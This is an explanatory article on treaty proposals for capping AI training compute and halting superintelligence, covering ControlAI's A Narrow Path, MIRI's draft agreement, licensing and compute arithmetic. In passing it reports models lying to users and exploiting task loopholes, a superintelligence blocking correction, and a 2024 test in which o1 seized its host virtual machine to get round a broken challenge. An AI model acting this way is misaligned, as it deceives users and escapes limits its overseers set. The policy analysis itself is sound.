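# Proposals for a global cap on AI training compute and an international halt on superintelligence

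## What the proposals ask for and how they arose

A global cap on AI training compute is a proposed international limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. An international halt on superintelligence is a proposed ban on work toward AI far more capable than humans, lasting until stated conditions are met. Researchers and campaigners began drafting treaties for both in 2023, during the wave of policy activity that followed the launch of ChatGPT, and often combined the two in one text. No government wrote any of the main texts. The best-known drafts come from ControlAI, a non-profit founded and led by Andrea Miotti, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation with a technical governance team.

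### Training, compute and superintelligence

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. An algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, describes how in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The network performs a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a formula scores the result. The algorithm then works out which small changes to the weights would raise the score, makes them, and repeats the process. The whole computation is called a training run, and using the finished model to answer a question is called inference.

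Treaty drafters need a broad definition of a training run, because a developer can keep improving a model long after the first run ends. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, they would need around a billion years to do that many.

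Drafters favor compute as a measure partly because experiments have shown that models tend to improve as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, found that most of them use a compute threshold to identify the models that need control.

The other attraction of capping compute is that it depends on physical hardware. AI chips are scarce and their origin can be traced, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and can cross any border. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks: NVIDIA in the United States designs most of the cutting-edge chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the lithography machines TSMC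 needs. According to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and frontier development takes thousands of chips. The data centres that house them use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images.

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so any fixed limit becomes outdated. The proposals therefore allow their limits to be revised.

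Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is the definition Scher and colleagues use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) requires only that a system exceed human-level performance in "most or all domains". The If Anyone Builds It draft uses a different test, whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely run that test, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

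Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a related term, means roughly AI at human level in every domain. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues aim to prevent superintelligence, but want to halt development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, since such a system could quickly lead to superintelligence.

### The argument for a global halt

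Advocates argue that because an algorithm sets a model's weights, nobody can write a goal into it directly or say with confidence how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues cite current failures as evidence that developers lack control: users can persuade models to ignore their restrictions, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts. People notice and correct such faults in today's systems, but a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could prevent them from correcting it. Engineers usually learn safety from accidents, but the first serious accident with superintelligence might leave nobody able to learn from it.

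Advocates therefore argue that even a modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify a cap or halt. Scher and colleagues start from a 10% chance of human extinction and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and far smaller disasters.

A system that escapes control in one country endangers all the others, so a careful country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem in which no state wants a machine that goes rogue, but each sees real benefits in AI and fears falling behind.

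Aguirre adds that winning the race would not bring safety either. If one country seems close to success, its rivals will reason that the system will either escape control, which threatens everyone, or stay under control, which threatens them. Either way, they have a motive to sabotage or attack the project. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that if no state gains from a technology that would strip all states of sovereignty, all of them could in principle agree to prohibit it.

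Advocates also argue against waiting for clearer signs of danger. They say developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous capability. Once such a model exists, controlling training is no longer enough, and governments would have to police its use as well. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could shorten the final stage before superintelligence to months or a few years. Chips are also spreading and methods are improving. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor.

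Several links in this chain are open to dispute. The 10% figure is a matter of opinion, and opinions vary. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

Much also depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI reliably pursue what people want. Some developers hope to have early AGIs do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to trust. They concede that the plan might work if more cautious people carried it out, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

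Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would have drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, losses to industry, and new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They judge these smaller than the risks of a race. That judgement depends on the halt being effective, since a ban that restrained careful developers but missed a secret project could leave the world worse off. Browne's point about shared interest would also persuade only leaders who already believe that superintelligence would escape control. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

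### Four demands under similar names

News reports and campaign material often treat "pause", "ban" and "cap" as synonyms. They would bind different people to different things.

The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 would cap training compute. States would forbid any AI system whose development took more than an agreed amount of computation, whatever its purpose and however safe its makers thought it. Inspectors could check compliance by counting operations, without having to judge a system's intelligence. But a developer with better methods might reach a dangerous capability while staying under the limit.

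A prohibition on superintelligence forbids an outcome, and the clearest example is the Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its press release, republished as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until both scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

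Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the text, which calls for prohibiting development now and names conditions for allowing it later. It doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions are met, or which activities count as development. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so drafters who want an enforceable prohibition usually add a cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues propose such a cap, along with restrictions on some research.

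The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter explicitly did not call for a pause on other AI development.

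Pacing and licensing let development continue under conditions. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks it found unacceptable. Pacing controls how fast development proceeds. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of preparation. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should stretch over many years, "maybe a decade or so". Superintelligence is still the goal of this plan, which a supporter of prohibition might find unacceptable.

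Scher and colleagues argue that licensing is not enough because a regulator needs a standard to check applications against, and it has none if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Advocates of licensing can answer that the systems companies are building now fall short of superintelligence, and that auditors can learn from them. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that safety evaluations are an immature science and cannot certify that a model is safe.

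One document can contain several of these demands. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty includes a compute cap, a prohibition on AGI and superintelligence, and a regulated band below the cap. Aguirre combines compute caps with tiered licences and strict legal liability for the riskiest systems. Signatories of the 2023 letter endorsed only a pause of months, so their signatures don't show support for a treaty or an open-ended ban.

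### The main texts, 2023 to 2025

In less than three years, the proposals shifted from addressing companies to addressing states, and their time horizon grew from months to decades. In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti, Kasten and Bilge (2024) aimed to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. Aguirre endorsed that plan the following spring, but thought it would take more political will and coordination than his own, which relies on national caps and the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues set no end date for a halt, which they say may have to last decades.

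| Date | Text | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, pause letter | A pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | Miotti, treaty paper | A global compute cap and a ban on AGI and superintelligence |
| October 2024 | Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | National and international measures to prevent superintelligence for twenty years |
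| March 2025 | Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | Compute caps on training and operation, with liability and tiered licences |
| 2025 | If Anyone Builds It, draft treaty | A ban on superintelligence, with limits on training, chips and research |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement, text in Hardin | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues, MIRI agreement | A halt led by the United States and China, with verified limits on training and research |

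These texts differ in how finished they are. The statement is a single sentence. Miotti's 2023 paper has fourteen articles and even specifies the languages of the authentic versions. The If Anyone Builds It treaty was drafted by people who write that they are not policymakers, that their numbers are guesses, and that real negotiators would probably spread the contents over several treaties.

### How a treaty comes about

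A treaty drafted by private authors has no legal force, even if the text is complete. For a multilateral treaty, one or more governments usually have to sponsor the proposal, and a body such as the United Nations General Assembly then gives a mandate to negotiate. Delegates agree on a text and adopt it, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. As *Understanding International Law* explains, a state becomes a party only when it formally consents to be bound, most often by signing the treaty and then ratifying it. The treaty enters into force once it meets its own conditions, typically a set number of ratifications.

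The treaty that bans nuclear weapons went through all of these steps. In October 2016 Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa proposed a resolution to open negotiations. Reif (2016), in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, reports that a General Assembly committee passed it by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, despite heavy lobbying against it by France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate in December, and according to the United Nations' *UN Conference on Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons*, delegates adopted the text on 7 July 2017 after two rounds of talks that year. The treaty opened for signature that September. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the fiftieth ratification came in October 2020 and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. No nuclear-armed state had joined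 by then.

A state sponsor is a government that formally proposes a treaty text, a negotiating mandate or a resolution for a binding cap or halt. The six governments of 2016 meet the equivalent test for nuclear weapons. Retired ministers such as Browne, legislators who sign appeals and governments that endorse a non-binding declaration do not meet the test for AI. Parliaments do not qualify either. In 2016 the lower house of the Dutch parliament pressed its government to support the nuclear resolution, but the government abstained.

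Small or middling states could start talks on AI in the same way, but the nuclear precedent does not fit a halt well. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would enter into force once any two states ratified it. If neither had a frontier laboratory, the treaty would do little to reduce the danger he describes. MIRI therefore sketches a route that begins with the two leading powers, the United States and China. They would first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. Next they would set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that, and other countries would join later. Either government would count as a state sponsor if it formally proposed binding training limits, but not for making the promise about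 cyberattacks.

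## A Narrow Path: ControlAI's plan for a twenty-year prohibition

Miotti and colleagues published *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 because they said they could find no other plan that dealt comprehensively with the risk of human extinction from AI. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries pass laws and set up regulators to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1 (Stability), they build international institutions to keep rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, from undoing the national laws. Phase 2 (Flourishing) is a research programme to develop a science of intelligence and powerful AI under human control.

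Miotti explained the choice of twenty years in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He called the number a forcing function because a fixed period makes drafters check whether their measures would hold for that long. He expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years, and thought governments should allow two decades to build the institutions and the science. He said some people find that too short and others too long. Scher and colleagues propose a halt with no end date. They think a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

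Most AI development would remain legal. Miotti expected that if progress continued at its current rate, machines would take over most human labour during the twenty-year prohibition, even without superintelligence.

### The four conditions of Phase 0

Phase 0 has four safety conditions and six policies to implement them. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce the rules. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

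The first condition is that AIs must not improve other AIs. A system that could redesign itself, or design its successor, might undo every other limit. The policy behind this condition bars AI from "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", as quoted in *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a short online note. To exclude ordinary software, Miotti and his co-authors coined the term "found systems" for AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. The rule applies when one found system improves another. People may still improve AI, and handwritten programs may optimise other handwritten programs.

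Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that NVIDIA could keep using AI to design chips, and that a laboratory could use it to transcribe meetings. He wanted to stop developers from using GPT-4 for considerable help in developing GPT-5. Companies would need protocols against such use and would have to teach their employees that it is dangerous.

Under the second condition, no AI may be capable of breaking out of its environment, the virtual or physical setting in which its developer runs it. A separate prohibition enforces this and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Developers must not intentionally build a model that can break out. A developer that later discovers this ability in a model must remove or constrain it, or abandon the model if neither is possible. Outside inspectors would judge disputed cases.

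Miotti's example was o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024. The testers gave it a computer security challenge that a fault had made unsolvable. By Miotti's account, the model gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the challenge, started a new environment and solved the challenge there. It crossed one boundary but never left the server. Miotti acknowledged that people dispute whether this counts as breaking out.

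The third condition is that there must be no unbounded AIs. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and may still be discovering new abilities a year later, whereas engineers can calculate how much traffic a bridge will carry before they build it. The policy allows deployment only with a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system will not do specified dangerous or illegal things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A safety case is fairly easy to make for narrow systems. A network that reads cancer scans cannot run code, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, produces only protein structures. For a general model, a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry, or use techniques that reveal how the model works internally. Miotti would let the companies choose the method. He thought it possible to bound a general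 system but conceded that nobody had done it.

The fourth condition limits general intelligence, so that no system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks. A licensing regime would enforce the limit mainly through a threshold on training compute, because nobody can measure general intelligence directly. As a safeguard, regulators would also compare AI systems with human remote workers on the same tasks, and would treat a system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed the compute threshold.

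### Licences and compute limits

The licensing system appears in detail in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later policy brief. It has three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers' identities |
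| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Approval of changes, automatic where capabilities do not rise significantly |

The prohibitions apply below these thresholds too. A small model that could escape its environment would be illegal however little compute went into it.

Miotti also wanted to limit the total computing power of each data centre. This would create a breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheating state would need to build a weapon. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, for example, a site would take about three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. An operator who wanted to finish sooner would have to smuggle in chips, which inspectors might notice. Miotti hoped that chips would eventually report whether a training run had a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that on-chip metering and similar tools do not yet exist in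 a form good enough for governance. But the limit on data centres can start without them, since the buildings are hard to hide.

Better algorithms are harder to regulate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress, and they would restrict research for this reason. *A Narrow Path* would let human researchers keep looking for the next such advance. Regulators would have to catch the result with the remote-worker test, which they can apply only after someone has trained the model. A reader commenting on the summary by Miotti and colleagues called this the plan's primary weakness.

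Another reader asked who would turn off a dangerous model. Under the plan, the developer or the compute provider would do it in an emergency. Since a shutdown would cost them money, the reader suggested giving regulators the power to shut models down and letting companies sue for damages if regulators used it needlessly.

An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that licensing could leave critical gaps if the agency is technically weak or the requirements are vague, and that overly broad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

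### A 2026 coding agent under the conditions

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to make a training method more efficient. The agent reads the code, writes changes, runs experiments on the company's computers and uses the results to choose the next experiment.

It fails the first condition. Both the agent and the model it helps to improve are found systems, and choosing and running experiments is a major role on any reasonable reading. The plan's exemptions suit older tools. They cover writing "trivial functions" and letting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, correct typos. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers. By late 2026 AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so the practice he most wanted to prevent is now routine.

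The agent would probably fail the second condition as well, because the developer would have to show that it could not get past its permissions. An agent that is good at programming is likely to be good at finding faults in the software that confines it. Its use of the company's computers would not itself be a breakout, since it has permission to use them.

The effect of the third condition depends largely on what a regulator would accept as a safety case. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A developer might leave chemistry out of the training data, but it could not leave out programming and still have a product. It would have to train the model to refuse harmful requests and monitor how the model is used. These measures provide much less assurance than engineers have about a bridge.

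The agent could pass the fourth condition if it is not superhuman at general tasks. The developer would need a training licence if training the agent's underlying model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as it already did for leading models in early 2025. The licensing rules would also apply if the agent outperformed remote workers. The developer could in principle obtain a licence, but not while the agent was breaking the other rules.

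If a bank used the same agent to repair its payment software, the first condition would no longer be a problem, but the second and third would still apply. So a regulator would need to know how customers use a model as well as what it can do.

### Defining a prohibited capability

Critics have objected most to the ban on AIs improving AIs. *Critique of The Narrow Path* calls the ban extreme and its boundary extremely fuzzy. Many programmers let an AI draft a function and then edit it. They could often have written the code themselves more slowly, so it is unclear how much time the AI must save before its contribution becomes "major". Laboratories would fiercely resist a strict boundary because it would interfere with their basic work, while a loose one would achieve little. The critique recommends less burdensome rules centred on control evaluations, which test whether a developer could contain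 a model that was trying to cause harm.

Miotti and colleagues answered a similar objection by saying that their definition of found systems confined the rule to a very small subset of AI activities. A reader replied that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems. The definition exempts a factory that runs handwritten optimisation software, but hardly anyone at an AI laboratory. ControlAI intends the heavy burden on laboratories because it believes the danger lies there, but it is unclear whether legislators would impose that burden.

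Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, doubts that self-improvement is as likely as people generally assume. He argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the more capable system that resulted, just as humans do. If he is right, regulators should give more attention to other risks. But his argument is about what an AI would choose to do, whereas in the coding example the engineer chooses the goal.

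The ban on breakouts raises a different drafting problem. ControlAI's general brief says that AI systems must not "be able to escape" their environments. The British edition of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* says only that they "must not escape", as does ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the US government. The general wording would make it illegal to build a system that can escape, while the narrower wording would be violated only once a system had escaped, which may be too late. The stricter rule is safer, but it requires developers to prove that a model cannot escape while they are still discovering what it can do.

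Miotti answers such difficulties by saying that every law has edge cases and that courts can settle them. That is reasonable within one country, but the United States and China have no common court for AI, and each would have to accept a judgement about models that the other keeps secret.

Aguirre suggests instead prohibiting AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of the properties would take major effort to manage. This definition gives negotiators a clearer picture of what they want to ban, although they would still need to agree on tests for each property.

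### International institutions and the science of intelligence

National laws would come under pressure if other countries continued development, so Phase 1 begins with non-proliferation. Developers could not release the weights of sufficiently dangerous models. Critics of such controls fear surveillance, but Miotti thinks free release would lead to more of it, because if everyone had a dangerous model at home, governments could prevent a disaster only by watching everyone.

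The plan's monitoring body is an International AI Safety Commission. Miotti compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The commission would track stocks of computing power, check that each country had a licensing regime and enforced the safety conditions, and let countries monitor one another. Member countries would impose sanctions on those that tried to get around the system.

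A second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would be an international laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. Under national-security protection, it could do more advanced research than private companies would be allowed to. It would share what it proved safe with the participating countries, which would give them a reason to join and an alternative to racing each other.

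Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti, asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on receiving those benefits. Miotti conceded that even a fully controllable AI for chemistry and biology could help someone create a new pathogen. GUARD might therefore release some results only to participating governments. This makes the offer less attractive, since the most powerful results are likely to be the ones GUARD has most reason to restrict.

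In 1946 American officials proposed, in the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the proposal failed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that plans for an international AI agency or research monopoly face some of the same obstacles. It is more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if the larger plans fail. In response to such doubts, Miotti argues that the IAEA exists and works fairly well, and that the alternative to cooperation is for one nuclear power to try to force another to stop.

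Phase 2 would give researchers a theory of intelligence and reliable ways to measure it, so that they could predict a system's abilities before building it and stop safely short of superintelligence. They would also write precise specifications of what an AI may and may not do, and prove mathematically that at least its core components comply. Miotti points out that engineers have used such proofs for some military helicopter software.

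Docker objected that inventors usually build a working product before anyone has the theory, as with the steam engine. Miotti agreed that AI could be built this way and said that companies were already doing so. Like other advocates of a halt, he feared an accident that nobody would survive to learn from. Physicists at least had a theory they could use to calculate whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

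Phase 0 regulators would need some of this science long before Phase 2 delivered it, because they could not limit general intelligence precisely without a way to measure it. Miotti proposes starting with crude measures, such as the remote-worker test, and improving them, as scientists did with temperature, which people first judged by putting their hands in hot and cold water.

### The red-teaming sprint and the problem of China

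In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, held a sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the plan. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed all six Phase 0 policies. He found vague definitions and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. He also argued that states needed stronger incentives to sign, that the licensing framework was inequitable, and that the plan made no provision for rare, extreme events. He proposed an oversight framework that would start with chip manufacturing.

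Miotti had already partly answered two of these points. He argued that crude definitions can improve with use, and that states would have reason to join both for a share in GUARD's results and for their own survival. Like Browne's point about shared interest, the survival argument would persuade only governments that already fear superintelligence. Countries would also have to accept the restrictions before GUARD had produced any results to share.

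Another participant in the sprint examined whether Phase 0 would work in China's political system and found that it relies on a regulator that can defy the government, which China doesn't have. Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party and could come under pressure to overlook a favoured company's violations. Local officials, whose careers depend on growth and investment, would do much of the daily enforcement. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

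The participant proposed replacing the requirement for independence with requirements for competence and verification. China's civil nuclear regulators are part of Party-led ministries, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and by most accounts do their job well. A similar model could suit AI, although inspectors would have to examine software and research as well as physical sites.

National incentives may be harder to fix. China depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, which gives it a reason to comply with a treaty that keeps trade open. As its own chip industry improves, it would lose less by leaving. The United States is already in that position, so the objection applies to both countries. *A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states in Phase 1, after the national restrictions have begun, but the participant argued that rewards for staying and penalties for leaving should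 be in place from the start.

### What ControlAI has changed

In later policy briefs, ControlAI concentrated on national regulators. It kept the prohibitions on superintelligent AI, unbounded AI, breakouts and AIs improving AIs, but left out the twenty-year period, the International AI Safety Commission and GUARD. It proposed that governments build on their existing AI safety institutes. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would become a statutory regulator under the science ministry. In the United States, its counterpart would become an independent agency under a commission balanced between the two parties, and fees from AI companies could pay for it.

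ControlAI also adjusted its arguments to its audience. In March 2025 it told the Trump administration in a submission that strict limits on AGI were compatible with American dominance in AI. It recommended an international deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and pay a fair share of the cost. The 2024 plan had instead proposed a commission under which countries would monitor one another. ControlAI's general brief would let regulators delete AI systems and prosecute offenders, but the British and American versions do not mention these powers.

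The American submission warned that AGI able to match humans at every economically valuable task might be only two to four years away and would endanger everyone. Yet its explicit limit on intelligence applies only to AI that surpasses humans at general tasks. For a system that only equalled them, the main safeguards would be licensing and the ban on AIs improving AIs, a condition that laboratories now routinely break. In 2026 Miotti again put the international demand first, calling for a treaty to ban superintelligence.

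## How a cap on training compute works

States can enforce a compute cap only if they agree on how many operations a training run will take, preferably before it starts. ControlAI's plan uses that number mainly to decide who needs a licence, while MIRI's draft agreement uses it to decide which training is legal at all, so the counting method matters more in MIRI's draft.

### Estimating the compute in a training run

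For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, another word for weights. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the network multiplies once and adds once per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

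DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the rule works. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion it uses for each token count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times 37 billion times 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues use. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give an answer about eighteen times too high.

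The rule covers the main training run. It leaves out failed experiments, the computing used to prepare data, and any later training, so a treaty needs its own counting rules. One of these concerns precision, because developers can speed up training by using less precise numbers, which take up 16 or 8 bits of memory instead of 32. Under Article II of MIRI's draft, inspectors would use the total number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't count an 8-bit operation as half an operation. Miotti defined FLOP in the 2023 treaty as 32-bit operations and included no rule for converting other formats. Read literally, that definition would miss most of the computation in a modern training run.

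Compute is harder to count for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. He would also count fine-tuning and data preparation, but not trial models that people had judged and discarded. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the computation that adjusts a model's own parameters, so a distilled model could fall well under the cap. Officials could still block distillation by leaving it off the list of techniques that MIRI's draft allows in larger runs.

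### MIRI's limits

Article II of MIRI's draft sets four limits:

| Limit | Level | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Developers must report larger runs in advance and obtain approval |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further than this |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may carry out a larger training run |
| Chip cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must sit in declared, monitored facilities |

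Article IV sets out the procedure for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on the approved list. Officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can stop the run if the model's capabilities or behaviour worry them. They can also grant exemptions, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests, and some exempt runs could go above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

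The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. No treaty could stop people from running the released models. But improving them substantially takes computing power, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and limits it to 10²³ FLOP.

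The main cap is below the level of several well-known models, including some that anyone can download:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of MIRI's cap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 |

The figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model, comes from the research group Epoch AI and is the largest in its list of known training runs. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use to train their leading models, so the figures for 2026 models are hard to estimate precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest runs probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times MIRI's cap. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued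 after Grok 4, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and individual companies do depart from the trend.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the compute used to train existing models. They write that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they want a margin in case training methods improve. They point to earlier treaties that set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

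### What sixteen chips can do

The cluster limit is meant to make illegal training outside monitored facilities too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 10¹⁵. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might achieve half of that. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, 10²³ in five months and 10²⁴ in four years.

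The same chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume this speed in their own calculation, which finds that sixteen unmonitored chips would reach the Monitored Threshold (the reporting rule) in 7.3 days and the Strict Threshold (the main cap) in two years. Two years is the safer figure for planning, since DeepSeek has already trained a leading model largely in 8-bit.

Limiting chip speed could not enforce the cap in large data centres, where 100,000 H100s running at half speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. Inspectors there would therefore have to know what the chips were doing.

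A cheat might also try to link many small sites. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks if the connections between them caused no delay. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft, calls such distributed training one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on unmonitored hardware in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering their permitted size, which would make inspection more intrusive.

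### How better methods erode a cap

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap less restrictive over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer training at the cap can achieve what originally took *r*ᵗ times the cap. A capability that originally took *k* times the cap therefore becomes achievable under it after log *k* / log *r* years.

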